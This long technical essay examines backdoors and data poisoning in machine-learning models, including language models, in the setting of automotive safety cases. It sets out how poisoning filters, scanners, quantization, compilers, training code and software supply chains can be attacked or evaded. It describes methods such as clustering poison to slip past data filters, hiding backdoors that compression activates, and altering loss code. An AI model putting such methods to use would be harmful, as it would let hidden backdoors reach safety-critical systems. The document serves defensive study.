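In Microsoft's figures for backdoors that produce fixed replies, the scanner caught 36 of 41 and raised no false alarms. At those rates, a clean scan lowers a language model's chance of having a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If half of the plausible backdoors are of kinds the scanner cannot detect, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180. If the attacker adjusted the backdoor until it passed the same scanner before publishing the model, the chance stays at 1 in 100.

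The starting figure is invented, and nobody has good data for a real one. A safety case should therefore avoid a claim such as "the detector contains no backdoor". A supplier could defend the narrower claim that a named scanner, applied to the exact version of the detector that runs on the car's chip, found no patch below a stated size that removes boxes around people. The supplier should also report how often the scanner caught backdoors, including unreliable ones, that a separate team had planted in detectors of the same design, and how often it flagged clean detectors.

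A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the scanner produces a patch, engineers can print it, hold it beside a test dummy and see whether the bounding box around the dummy disappears. If it does, they have a reproducible hazard and a reason to stop the release.

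## Do data-quality controls catch deliberate poisoning?

The supplier in the running example still has its million labelled images, and finding the 100 altered ones may be easier than finding their effect in the detector's weights. Safety standards already require developers to check training data. But the people who wrote those requirements were mostly thinking of accidental defects, such as careless labels or too few night scenes, and an attacker can read the requirements and try to evade the checks.

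### Controls for accidental defects

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers data. It has subclauses on dataset requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, and its longest subclause is on dataset safety analysis. According to Hawkins, this analysis must identify "potential dataset insufficiencies", their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. The developer must then specify countermeasures.

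*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that the standard expects of a dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. It also shows how to turn such properties into tests. One example requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails. This test detects when a labeller has skipped whole images, but it would miss the deletion of one person's box from an image where other people still have boxes, because the image would still count as annotated.

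For the safety analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest established methods such as a hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply guide words like "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a process. Applying "no" to bounding boxes gives the defect in the running example, a person without a box. The method can therefore find this failure, but engineers who assume a tired labeller caused it will choose a countermeasure for scattered mistakes. Abbaspour and colleagues leave the security of datasets, including protection against unauthorized changes, to future research.

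*The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, goes through model development step by step and lists how each step could fail. Its checks on incoming data look for outliers, missing values and duplicates. It mentions security breaches mainly as a danger to sensitive data, although the access controls and audit logs it recommends would also help against tampering. Data safety guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) more directly names poisoning, alongside bias and omission, as a problem with training data.

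Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets similar rules for high-risk AI systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The Act covers data poisoning separately, in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Cars have their own type-approval law, so Article 10 affects them only indirectly, through rules the European Commission writes under that law.

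CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) maps European rules to international standards on data quality. The main series for machine learning is ISO/IEC 5259. Part 1, which covers overview and terminology, became a European standard in 2025. Other parts cover quality measures, management and governance.

Measures of average quality are better suited to accidental errors than to deliberate poisoning. If labellers forget 10,000 boxes at random, the mistakes have little in common, whereas the attacker's 100 missing boxes all train the detector to make the same exception. Yet if the other labels are right, the poisoned dataset is 99.99% accurate, compared with 99% for the one with 10,000 forgotten boxes.

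### The controls against four attacks

The table compares the running example with three other attacks: swapping labels in bulk, clean-label poisoning, and replacing images on the web after a dataset's publisher has listed their URLs. The last would affect the public pretrained model rather than the supplier's own images. Each entry assumes the attacker has not tried to evade the control being assessed.

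| Control | Wrong labels in bulk | 100 missing boxes beside the sticker | Clean-label poisoning | Web images replaced after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 3,000 labels | Catches it | 26% chance of including one | Labels look right | Only if the audit includes one that contradicts its caption |
| Completeness and representativeness | Only if class counts shift | No | No | No, if the new images look typical |
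| Search for duplicates | No | Only if the attacker added copies | Only if the attacker added copies | Only if many addresses serve one image |
| Outlier filter | Weak if errors are common | Uncertain | Often poor | Uncertain |
| Comparison with a second model | Catches it | Probably | No | Only if the caption is wrong |
| Independent test set | Catches it, because accuracy falls | No | No | No |
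| Hash recorded at delivery or listing | Only for later changes | Only for later changes | Only for later changes | Catches it |

Completeness and representativeness checks count features such as rain, darkness or partly hidden people. Removing 100 boxes hardly changes those counts, and developers won't count people beside a sticker they haven't noticed. In Hawkins's example, the developer finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. This is sensible for safety, but each new source of images gives an attacker another place to add poison.

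A search for duplicates is more likely to catch poisoning. Abbaspour and colleagues describe using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when an image changes only slightly, to find overlaps between training and test data. If the attacker copied 100 photographs, added the sticker to the copies and deleted a box from each, a supplier could find them all by searching for near-identical images with contradictory labels. But an attacker who altered the originals, or photographed new scenes, would leave no such pairs.

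### How many labels to check

Hawkins's developer trains the labellers and then checks a random sample of bounding boxes. If a dataset has $N$ images, of which $k$ are altered, and the supplier checks $n$ of them, the probability that the sample includes at least one altered image is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

If 100 of 1,000,000 images are altered, an audit of 3,000 has about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The supplier would have to check about 30,000 images to raise that chance to 95%.

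An audit can sample an altered image and still miss the attack. If labellers get 1% of images wrong by accident, an audit of 3,000 finds about 30 ordinary mistakes and, on average, 0.3 altered images. The auditor would probably record a missing box beside the sticker as another mistake, correct it and leave the other 99 altered images in the dataset. A supplier that accepts error rates of up to about 1% would accept this dataset. The auditor could notice that the sticker recurs only after seeing at least two altered images.

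| Images checked | At least one altered image in the sample | At least two | At least one recognised, if the checker recognises 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26% | 4% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 81% | 26% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The last column is for subtler alterations. If the clean-label poisoning is good, the checker might not recognise any of the altered images, and then even an audit of all 1,000,000 images would miss the poisoning.

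If a supplier saves work by auditing only images labeled as containing people, the audit will leave out every image from which the attacker deleted the only box.

A second model can instead select the images for review. Abbaspour and colleagues describe an automated annotation check that uses general-purpose vision models to locate likely errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a model finds the person in 97% of the altered images and also disagrees with the labels on 2% of the clean ones. Reviewers would then check about 20,000 images, including 97 altered ones. A random audit of the same size would include about two. A reviewer who sees 97 people without bounding boxes, all beside the same sticker, might well become suspicious.

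Comparing the labels with a second model's predictions is probably the best of the ordinary quality checks for the running example. It doesn't catch clean-label poisoning, because the second model agrees with the labels. It can also fail if both models inherited the same backdoor from a shared pretrained model.

### Test data with the attacker's labels

Hawkins's developer sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests. If the carmaker's supplier did this after labelling, about 20 of the 100 altered images would be in the test set without their boxes. A backdoored detector that ignored the people in those images would score as correct, and a clean detector that found those people would be penalised for false detections.

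Hawkins guards against such problems with a further verification dataset, created by people who take no part in development. Independence in ISO/PAS 8800 likewise means preventing information from leaking between datasets through shared sources or collection methods. A dishonest labeller at the contractor could not then alter the verification labels. But verification images from other streets would not contain the sticker either, so they would not trigger the backdoor.

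Even heavy poisoning may barely lower a model's accuracy on clean data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that backdoors in classifiers for pictures of clothing reduced this accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. The largest drop occurred with 20% of the training data poisoned, 2,000 times the share in the running example.

The supplier could learn more by having different people relabel the test images set aside from the original collection. The 20 altered images would then count as misses. But the 200,000 test images could also include thousands of ordinary misses, so engineers would still have to look through all the misses for an object that some of them share.

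### Filters designed to find poison

Some filters look for traces that poisoned examples leave inside a model. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, then records the activations in one of its later layers for all images with the same label. If a stop sign with a sticky note has been labeled "speed limit", the model gives it that label for a different reason than it does a real speed-limit sign, so the activations for the two signs may differ too.

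*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced a filter that sorts a network's activations for each label into two groups, in the hope that one group comes from the poisoned images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) explains that the sorting algorithm always returns two groups, even when every image is clean. Its version of the filter therefore flags the smaller group only if it accounts for no more than 35% of the images with that label.

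*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) instead looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. Let $a_i$ be the activations for image $i$, $\bar a$ their average over images with that label, and $v$ the direction. The image's score is

$$s_i = \langle a_i - \bar a,\, v\rangle^2$$

If the trigger shifts all the poisoned images in the same direction, those images should score high, and the developer can remove the highest-scoring images before retraining.

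Both filters work well on crude poison. *RPP* (2026) compared them with newer filters, including ASSET, on the same attacks. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of poisoned images found and the second is the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (wrong labels) | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 89.9% / 17.8% |
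| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 61.3% / 5.1% | 45.6% / 17.9% | 52.9% / 15.4% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 92.1% / 4.3% |

ASSET was much better than the older filters against Narcissus but found only about half of the poison from Sleeper Agent. A supplier who does not know which attack to expect cannot rely on any one of these filters.

False alarms also create a safety risk. At a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, activation clustering would flag about 28,000 clean images in a dataset of a million. Reviewing every flagged image takes about as much work as the 95% random audit, although it should find far more of the poison. Deleting them all without review takes less work, but the flagged images will tend to be unusual ones, such as a wheelchair user in snow. A pedestrian detector needs those images, so filtering out poison can make the dataset less complete.

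Results on other attacks are worse. On German traffic signs, *PiDAn* (2022) found that spectral signatures caught less than 30% of the poison even after removing 15% of the samples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used clean-label poison in which the trigger is not visible. In most of its tests, the filter found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, even though it was given the class to examine.

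The running example has far less poison, relative to clean data, than most of these experiments. NIST (2025) notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that such filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) found that both filters failed against its attack when 0.4% of the data was poisoned, 40 times the share in the running example. With only 100 altered images, activation clustering might separate day images from night images instead of poisoned images from clean ones.

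These filters are also harder to apply to a pedestrian detector, because they compare examples with the same label and a deleted box leaves no labelled person to compare. The supplier would have to apply them to the background patches the detector learned from, which include walls, trees and empty road. The success rates published for image classifiers may not hold for detectors.

Some clean-label attacks are easier to detect. The altered dog picture described earlier produces activations like those of a fish picture, so most of its nearest neighbours in the network are labelled "fish" while it is labelled "dog". *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* reports that a filter that looks for such disagreements found over 99% of the poison from two attacks of this kind.

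Another approach relies on the fact that models often learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so the error on them is lower. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that no fixed threshold separates the two exactly, because some clean examples are also easy to learn. The method therefore keeps the half of the data with the lowest error and makes the model unlearn the rest, which leaves a higher share of poison among the low-error examples. The developer uses the resulting model, which has learned the backdoor strongly, to pick out poisoned examples before training a clean model.

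### Attackers who know the filter

Filters for accidental defects rely on bad examples occurring independently, as sensor noise does. One common filter removes any example that is far from its nearest neighbours. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an attacker can evade this filter by placing several poisoned examples close together. Each example then has near neighbours and passes, even though the whole group is far from the clean data.

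Other filters measure how far each example is from its class average, which a few poisoned examples hardly change. To evade these filters, Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging examples that stayed within the distance limit. Poisoned examples also don't need to have a high training error. The attacker can choose a bad model that fits the training data well and then construct examples that steer training towards it.

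"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" reports attacks designed to get past data filters, tested on simple linear classifiers against five filters. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a film-review classifier. The older attacks tested, which did not account for filters, failed to get past the same five. A supplier who tests a filter only on such older attacks could therefore badly overestimate how well it works.

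These attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate, which the carmaker would notice, and the attacker knew a lot, including the clean training data and the test set. They are therefore not direct evidence about backdoors in pedestrian detectors, but coordination can help someone planting a backdoor in the same way, since 100 similar images are each other's neighbours.

More recent filters have held up better in their developers' own tests. *GradSentry* (2026) examines how each example would change a language model's weights during fine-tuning. Clean examples tend to concentrate the change in a few directions, while poisoned ones spread it more evenly. In one test, the attacker knew the method, how it sets its threshold and which weights it examines, and tried to make poisoned examples resemble complicated clean ones. The filter still found all the poisoned examples in three question-answering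 datasets.

On one of those datasets, however, the reported scores imply that more than 40% of the removed examples were clean. The simulated attacker also used the same trigger and target output throughout, but a real attacker could change both. Independent teams would need to attack the filter before a supplier could give much weight to a perfect score.

Another defence limits the effect of the poison without having to find it. NIST describes methods that divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote of their outputs. With 1,000 parts, the 100 altered images can affect at most 100 models. If more than 600 models would detect a person when trained on clean data, a majority still will after the poisoning. This holds for any trigger and for clean-label poisoning. But each model would train on only 1,000 images, far too few for a good pedestrian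 detector, and the car would have to run all 1,000 models. The guarantee would also not apply if they all started from the same trojaned pretrained model.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison. The later finding about 250 poisoned documents, described above, casts some doubt on this advice, and a supplier should not assume that another million clean images would make the original 100 poisoned ones harmless.

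### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically construct another file with the same one. (A perceptual hash is different, because similar images should have similar codes.)

Hashes work well for detecting replaced web images. NSA recommends that a dataset's publisher record a hash for each image and that developers recompute it when they download the image. If an attacker has bought the domain and changed the picture, the hashes differ and the developer discards it. The check also rejects pictures that honest site owners have resized or saved again, but losing some good images is a small drawback. Hashes don't help with images collected by crawling the web without a curated list, because there is no earlier version to compare against.

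Even a strong hash can't detect poisoning that happened before the hash was computed. If someone edits a Wikipedia page just before the site is copied, the publisher computes the hash from the poisoned page, and every later check passes. The NSA therefore suggests copying pages in a random order or freezing edits long enough for people to review them, but acknowledges that edits that look valid to a reviewer are harder to stop.

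In the running example, the supplier hashes the images and labels on arrival and checks them again before training. If a bribed labeller deletes the 100 boxes before the contractor delivers the dataset, the hashes still match, because the boxes were already missing when the supplier first computed them. The check would detect an intruder deleting the boxes from the supplier's shared folder after delivery, unless the intruder could also replace the recorded hashes.

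Recording hashes earlier covers more of the process. A supplier could hash each photograph as it leaves the camera and record every label separately, so a later change to either would show. NSA recommends keeping such records in a signed, append-only database. Anyone who revises the data signs the revision, and developers stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check. Resized or cropped images that the developer keeps also get new entries, so an attacker cannot pass off an altered picture as routine processing without leaving a record.

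A digital signature identifies who approved a label, but a dishonest labeller can sign a false one. Signatures are most useful after somebody finds an altered image. Suppose 500 labellers each handled 2,000 images and one of them made all 100 alterations. With signed records, the supplier can trace a single suspicious image to that person and recheck 2,000 images instead of a million. If each employee has a separate account, the supplier can also use access logs to trace changes made in the shared folder.

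The verification data need similar protection. If the people who can edit the training images can also edit the verification set, an attacker could remove an image that happened to contain the sticker or delete the box from it. The carmaker can prevent this by keeping the set under separate accounts and giving the supplier only the results. This also stops an attacker from checking in advance which objects the set contains.

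## Compromised training tools and the qualification of tools

The detector can contain a backdoor even if nobody altered the supplier's million images and every hash matches. An attacker could instead have changed the software that trains, compresses or compiles the detector. None of that software goes into the car, but it produces the weights and machine code that do.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described an attack on a C compiler. Thompson first changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change.

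Thompson then added a second rule that made the compiler insert both rules into any new version of itself that it compiled. After installing the altered compiler, Thompson could delete both rules from the source. Clean source code now produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program, with "no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who relies on untrusted software to process it. The same applies to the supplier, whose engineers can review every line of the training script without seeing what the underlying tools do with it.

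### Training code that poisons clean data

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked the code that calculates the training error, usually called the loss. For each batch of images, the altered code calculates the ordinary loss $L_m$. It then adds the trigger to copies of the images, gives them the attacker's label and calculates a second loss, $L_b$. The training software receives the weighted sum

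$$L = \alpha_0 L_m + \alpha_1 L_b$$

and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it, as usual. The poisoned images exist only briefly in memory, so an audit of the dataset cannot find them. The attacker never sees the data or the model, and the code sets $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ itself as training proceeds.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs. The classifier's accuracy was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, and the trigger worked 99% of the time. With a toy figure as a physical trigger, accuracy on clean images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

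A careful reviewer could find the altered code, but the automated tests of three popular training libraries checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. The attack also uses extra time and memory, which a developer might notice. To make this less obvious, an attacker can alter only a tenth of the batches or wait until training is nearly finished.

Opening a model file can compromise the toolchain. Many PyTorch models use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. An attacker can add instructions that run when someone loads the file, and these could edit the training images or replace the loss code. Safer formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights and a description of their layout. They prevent this attack, but not a backdoor in the weights.

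### Compression that activates a backdoor

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer digits. If the tool rounds to the nearest 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can use this freedom to hide a backdoor in a pretrained model:

1. Train a malicious model and compress it.
2. Work out the range of values around each weight that would round to the same result.
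3. Train the uncompressed model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range.

In a quantization attack, the published model is harmless until a developer compresses it, which restores the malicious version. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) reports a language model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after compression. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a widely used family of more complex compression formats. Image models are vulnerable too. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) includes in its comparison an earlier quantization attack on image classifiers with an average success rate of 99.7%.

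The compression tool works correctly in all these attacks. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the attacker relies on developers testing the model at full precision before compressing it. An attacker who controls the tool can also change the direction in which it rounds, as *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes.

### Compilers that insert one

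In ImpNet, an attack similar to Thompson's, Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used neural network compiler, to add a trigger detector and a switch to the compiled model. The weights stay the same, so scanning them does not reveal the backdoor. The switch uses multiplication instead of a separate branch, so a branch coverage report would not list it as untested either.

The image trigger was a faint pattern of 10 by 10 pixels with $2^{300}$ possible versions, so no test set is likely to contain it by chance. The trigger worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Because the pattern changes each colour value by at most one step, a car's camera would probably not reproduce it. However, a malicious compiler could insert a detector for a sturdier trigger, such as a sticker.

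Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor in a model. Compilers reorder additions to save time, and because computers round each intermediate result, $(a+b)+c$ can differ very slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built models that magnify these differences. The trigger had no effect before compilation and worked 100% of the time afterwards, on six models and with three unmodified compilers. Four backdoor detectors found no backdoor in the uncompiled models.

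They also searched 100 popular models that they had not tampered with and found natural triggers in 31. The triggers relied on inputs for which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so a tiny rounding difference could change the answer. A safety engineer would want to know about such cases even though no attacker was involved.

### What attackers have done so far

In the compromises of machine-learning software described here, attackers stole credentials, files or computing power, or gained control of computers. There is no public evidence that any of these compromises changed a model's behaviour.

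People who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch distributed a genuine package of that name from its own server, but the installer gave priority to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where someone else had registered the name. According to PyTorch (2022), the malicious package uploaded system information and files, including login keys. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the malicious package's creator denied malicious intent and said the data had been deleted.

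In December 2024, attackers compromised the release process of Ultralytics, which publishes the popular YOLO object detectors, and added a cryptocurrency miner to several releases to take users' computing power. This case is the closest to the running example because developers use Ultralytics software to train detectors that find people.

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. The danger came from the loading instructions in the files rather than from the models' outputs.

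**LiteLLM, March and October 2026.** LiteLLM connects applications to language models from different providers. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff) reports that two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that these versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. On 21 October, attackers released another malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces that attack to a key that the company accidentally published in May and never revoked.

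Attackers compromised Microsoft's official agent-framework package in November 2026. They published two malicious versions about half an hour apart, according to Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) reports that these versions stole credentials.

This record is only partly reassuring, because stolen credentials can give an attacker access to the storage that holds training images or weights. The October malware could also load further code from elsewhere, according to *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), so the package's contents do not establish everything the attackers did. A hidden change to a model would also be much harder to notice than a miner or a stolen password.

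### How safety standards rate tools

Safety engineers have long known that a faulty tool can damage a sound design. Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 sets out a procedure for deciding how much evidence a tool needs:

1. Engineers identify the tool, its version and settings, and what they will use it for.
2. They rate its impact. If a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product, or prevent someone from detecting one, the rating is TI2. Otherwise it is TI1.
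3. They rate their confidence that they would prevent or detect such an error. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 anything lower.
4. They combine the ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 always gives TCL1. With TI2, the levels TD1, TD2 and TD3 give TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively.
5. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For the others, engineers can use evidence of successful past use, evaluate how the tool's makers developed it, test the tool, or choose one developed to a safety standard.

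For a TCL3 tool used on an ASIL D function, the standard highly recommends the last two methods and only recommends the first two.

IEC 61508 classifies tools by how they can affect the product. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, contributes nothing to the product's executable software or data. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the finished product. Evidence for a T3 tool can combine a history of successful use with validation tests.

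Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI. It covers AI development frameworks separately from other tools and adds principles for training and evaluating models. The part on frameworks adapts ideas from ISO/IEC TR 5469 to road vehicles. An informative annex covers optimising a model's parameters for the hardware on which it will run and analysing the resulting differences, which is relevant to backdoors that compression activates. The headings of Clause 15 mention confidence in tools but not deliberate tampering.

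### Rating the supplier's training framework

The supplier's training framework is clearly TI2 and T3, because an error in it can change the weights. The TD rating is harder to assign. If a bug makes the framework compute the wrong gradients, the detector will usually learn badly and fail its accuracy tests, so the supplier could reasonably choose TD1 or TD2 for such bugs, which gives TCL1 or TCL2 respectively.

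That confidence comes almost entirely from testing. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated that about three quarters of ISO 26262's software verification methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, do not work when people cannot interpret the implementation. Almost all of the testing methods still work if there is a specification. But tests are unlikely to include the sticker, so the supplier should choose TD3 for an error that appears only beside it, which makes the framework TCL3.

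The table applies the same reasoning to other tools. The ratings are illustrative and would depend on the supplier's checks.

| Tool | IEC 61508 class | Ordinary bugs | Hidden tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor for requirements | T1 | TCL1 | TCL3 if it can reach the training files |
| Labelling software | T3 | TCL2 | TCL3 |
| Training framework | T3 | TCL1 or TCL2 | TCL3 |
| Test software | T2 | TCL2 | TCL3 |
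| Compression tool and compiler | T3 | TCL1 or TCL2 | TCL3 |

Labelling software is T3 because the labels help determine the weights, even though it may look like an ordinary editor. Once engineers consider tampering, nearly every tool is rated TCL3, so the levels no longer help them decide where to focus.

### Passing qualification with a compromised tool

The text editor's rating shows a weakness in the method. Engineers rate a tool by its intended use, but a compromised tool can do something else. The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if nobody used the package. Similar malware in a tool with no role in training could alter the training code on the same computer.

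ISO 26262 sensibly limits evidence of past use to the version under consideration, so years of good experience with one release do not qualify the next. But thousands of developers could use a compromised release without complaint because none of them had seen the sticker that triggers the backdoor, and their experience would count in the release's favour.

Tests of a tool can miss an attack because the attacker knows what such tests look like. Malicious loss code that activates only when training is nearly complete will behave normally in a short qualification run. Compiler testers sometimes change a model in ways that should not affect its output, compile both versions and compare their outputs. Clifford and colleagues point out that this method finds ordinary bugs but would not detect ImpNet, because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

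Qualification helps even less when an uncompromised compression tool activates a backdoor, because the tool has no fault to find. The supplier has to examine the compressed and compiled detector with the same tests and scans used on the original. Comparing the two versions on clean images is not enough, because their predictions on such images matched every time in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

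The qualification procedure is still worth following because it requires the supplier to list its tools, their versions and what each one can affect. A security team needs the same list to decide which tools to protect.

### Pins, signatures and build records

Pinning means specifying the exact version of each package, preferably with its hash, so that the installer rejects anything else. A pinned hash would have stopped the false torchtriton package from replacing the genuine one. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that pinning also kept the malicious packages out of one of its deployment routes in March 2026. But OpenSourceMalware warns that lock files, which record pinned versions, would not have protected anyone who had already selected a malicious version of agent-framework.

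A supplier can reduce that risk by waiting a few weeks before adopting a new release, except for urgent security fixes. This delay would have avoided the malicious PyTorch, LiteLLM and agent-framework packages, which were all discovered within days. It would help less against a backdoor designed to stay dormant for years.

A digital signature on a model or package shows that someone with the right key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that after the March attack, LiteLLM separated testing from release, stopped using long-lived publishing credentials and signed its container images. LiteLLM says its own pipeline nevertheless "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October. The signature gave no protection because the attacker controlled the process that produced it.

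With a reproducible build, two people who compile the same source code in the same way get identical files. If their files differ, one of them may have a compromised computer or compiler. Comparing builds would have helped with Ultralytics, where the miner was in the released packages but not in the public source code. It does not help if both people use the same compromised compiler, as in Thompson's attack. David Wheeler developed a check for that case. The tester builds the suspect compiler from its source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the final file with the suspect compiler.

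Build provenance is a signed record of the source code, inputs and build system that produced a file. For the detector, it would list the hashes of the images and pretrained model, and the versions of the loss code, framework, compression tool and compiler. If the supplier later learns that a framework release was malicious, it can use these records to identify every detector trained with that release and tell the carmaker which cars have one. The records do not prove that any of the listed items is safe.

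Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify. A carmaker may find this difficult because the chipmaker may offer only its own proprietary compiler.

### How far repeat training can confirm a result

The supplier could train the detector again on a separate computer and compare the weights. Identical weights would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with only one of the computers. But graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny differences grow over thousands of steps, so two runs can end with different weights even without tampering. Fixed random seeds and deterministic software settings can sometimes prevent this, but they usually slow training and work only on matching hardware and software.

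If the weights differ, comparing accuracy won't reliably reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored detector can be as accurate as a clean one. The supplier can learn more by saving the weights before and after some training steps, along with the images and random numbers used, and recalculating those steps with separately written loss code. Without tampering, the two results for a single step should differ only by small rounding errors, whereas an altered loss would usually make a larger difference.

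The chance of checking an altered step follows the same formula as the random audit of labels. If the attacker alters a tenth of the steps, 30 randomly chosen checks have a 96% chance of including at least one. If the attacker alters only a tenth of the batches in the last tenth of training, which is 1% of all steps, the supplier needs about 300 checks for a similar chance. Training on a million images for 90 passes, with 256 images per batch, takes about 350,000 steps, so 300 checks add little computing. The choice of steps to check must be hidden from the compromised software, which could otherwise behave correctly on those steps.

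Repeating the steps checks only that the training software processed the data it received correctly. If the labeller had deleted the 100 boxes before training, every step would match, and both runs would produce a model that ignores people beside the sticker.

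## How safety and security processes divide the work

Checks on the training software cannot expose a dishonest labeller, so somebody has to be responsible for the labelling office. A carmaker's safety team and its security team could each reasonably think the other is doing this. Published guidance offers three ways to divide the work. The safety team can assume the security team has succeeded, the two teams can work separately and exchange findings, or they can build a single argument.

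### Safety inside a security environment

IEC TR 63069, published as IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), is a technical report on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central idea is the security environment, an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Security engineers create this environment under IEC 62443, and safety engineers work within it under IEC 61508. Safety engineers should assume the countermeasures are effective when they evaluate safety functions, according to the report's first guiding principle, which Ladkin quotes in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (2019).

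Ladkin reduces the method to four steps in *IEC TR 63069* (2019), a post on the System Safety mailing list:

1. Assess the security risks and choose countermeasures.
2. Define the security environment as that set of countermeasures.
3. Analyse the safety risks, assuming that security is assured.
4. Continue with ordinary safety development.

Bruce Hunter, a member of the group that wrote the report, defended the assumption in a personal capacity in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (2019). Hunter used another engineer's example of a railway interlocking, the system that keeps trains off conflicting routes. An attacker who can overwrite its software can make it do anything, including cause a collision, so a safety analysis of the original software is worth little without some protection against overwriting. Hunter added that nobody can predict how often attacks will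 succeed, because new vulnerabilities and methods keep appearing. A cautious engineer who cannot estimate a probability of failure has to set it to 1 and rely on something else. Hunter considered it impractical to merge safety and security risk management completely.

As Hunter explains them, the report's other two principles address how safety and security measures can undermine each other. For example, an emergency password meant for safety can let an intruder in, and an expired security certificate can block an interlocking.

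Ladkin agrees that countermeasures should be effective but objects to assuming that they are. The method does not require anyone to check that the security assessment is complete. In *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020), Ladkin calls the report's notion of a security environment "overly-strong", and in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (2020), Thomas calls the whole report a misleading guide. Ladkin prefers an ETSI specification that describes a security environment by listing the assets, threats and attackers considered. A safety engineer can notice what is missing from such a list. If the detector's list included malicious software updates but not false labels, the engineer would know that the assumption did not cover the 100 images.

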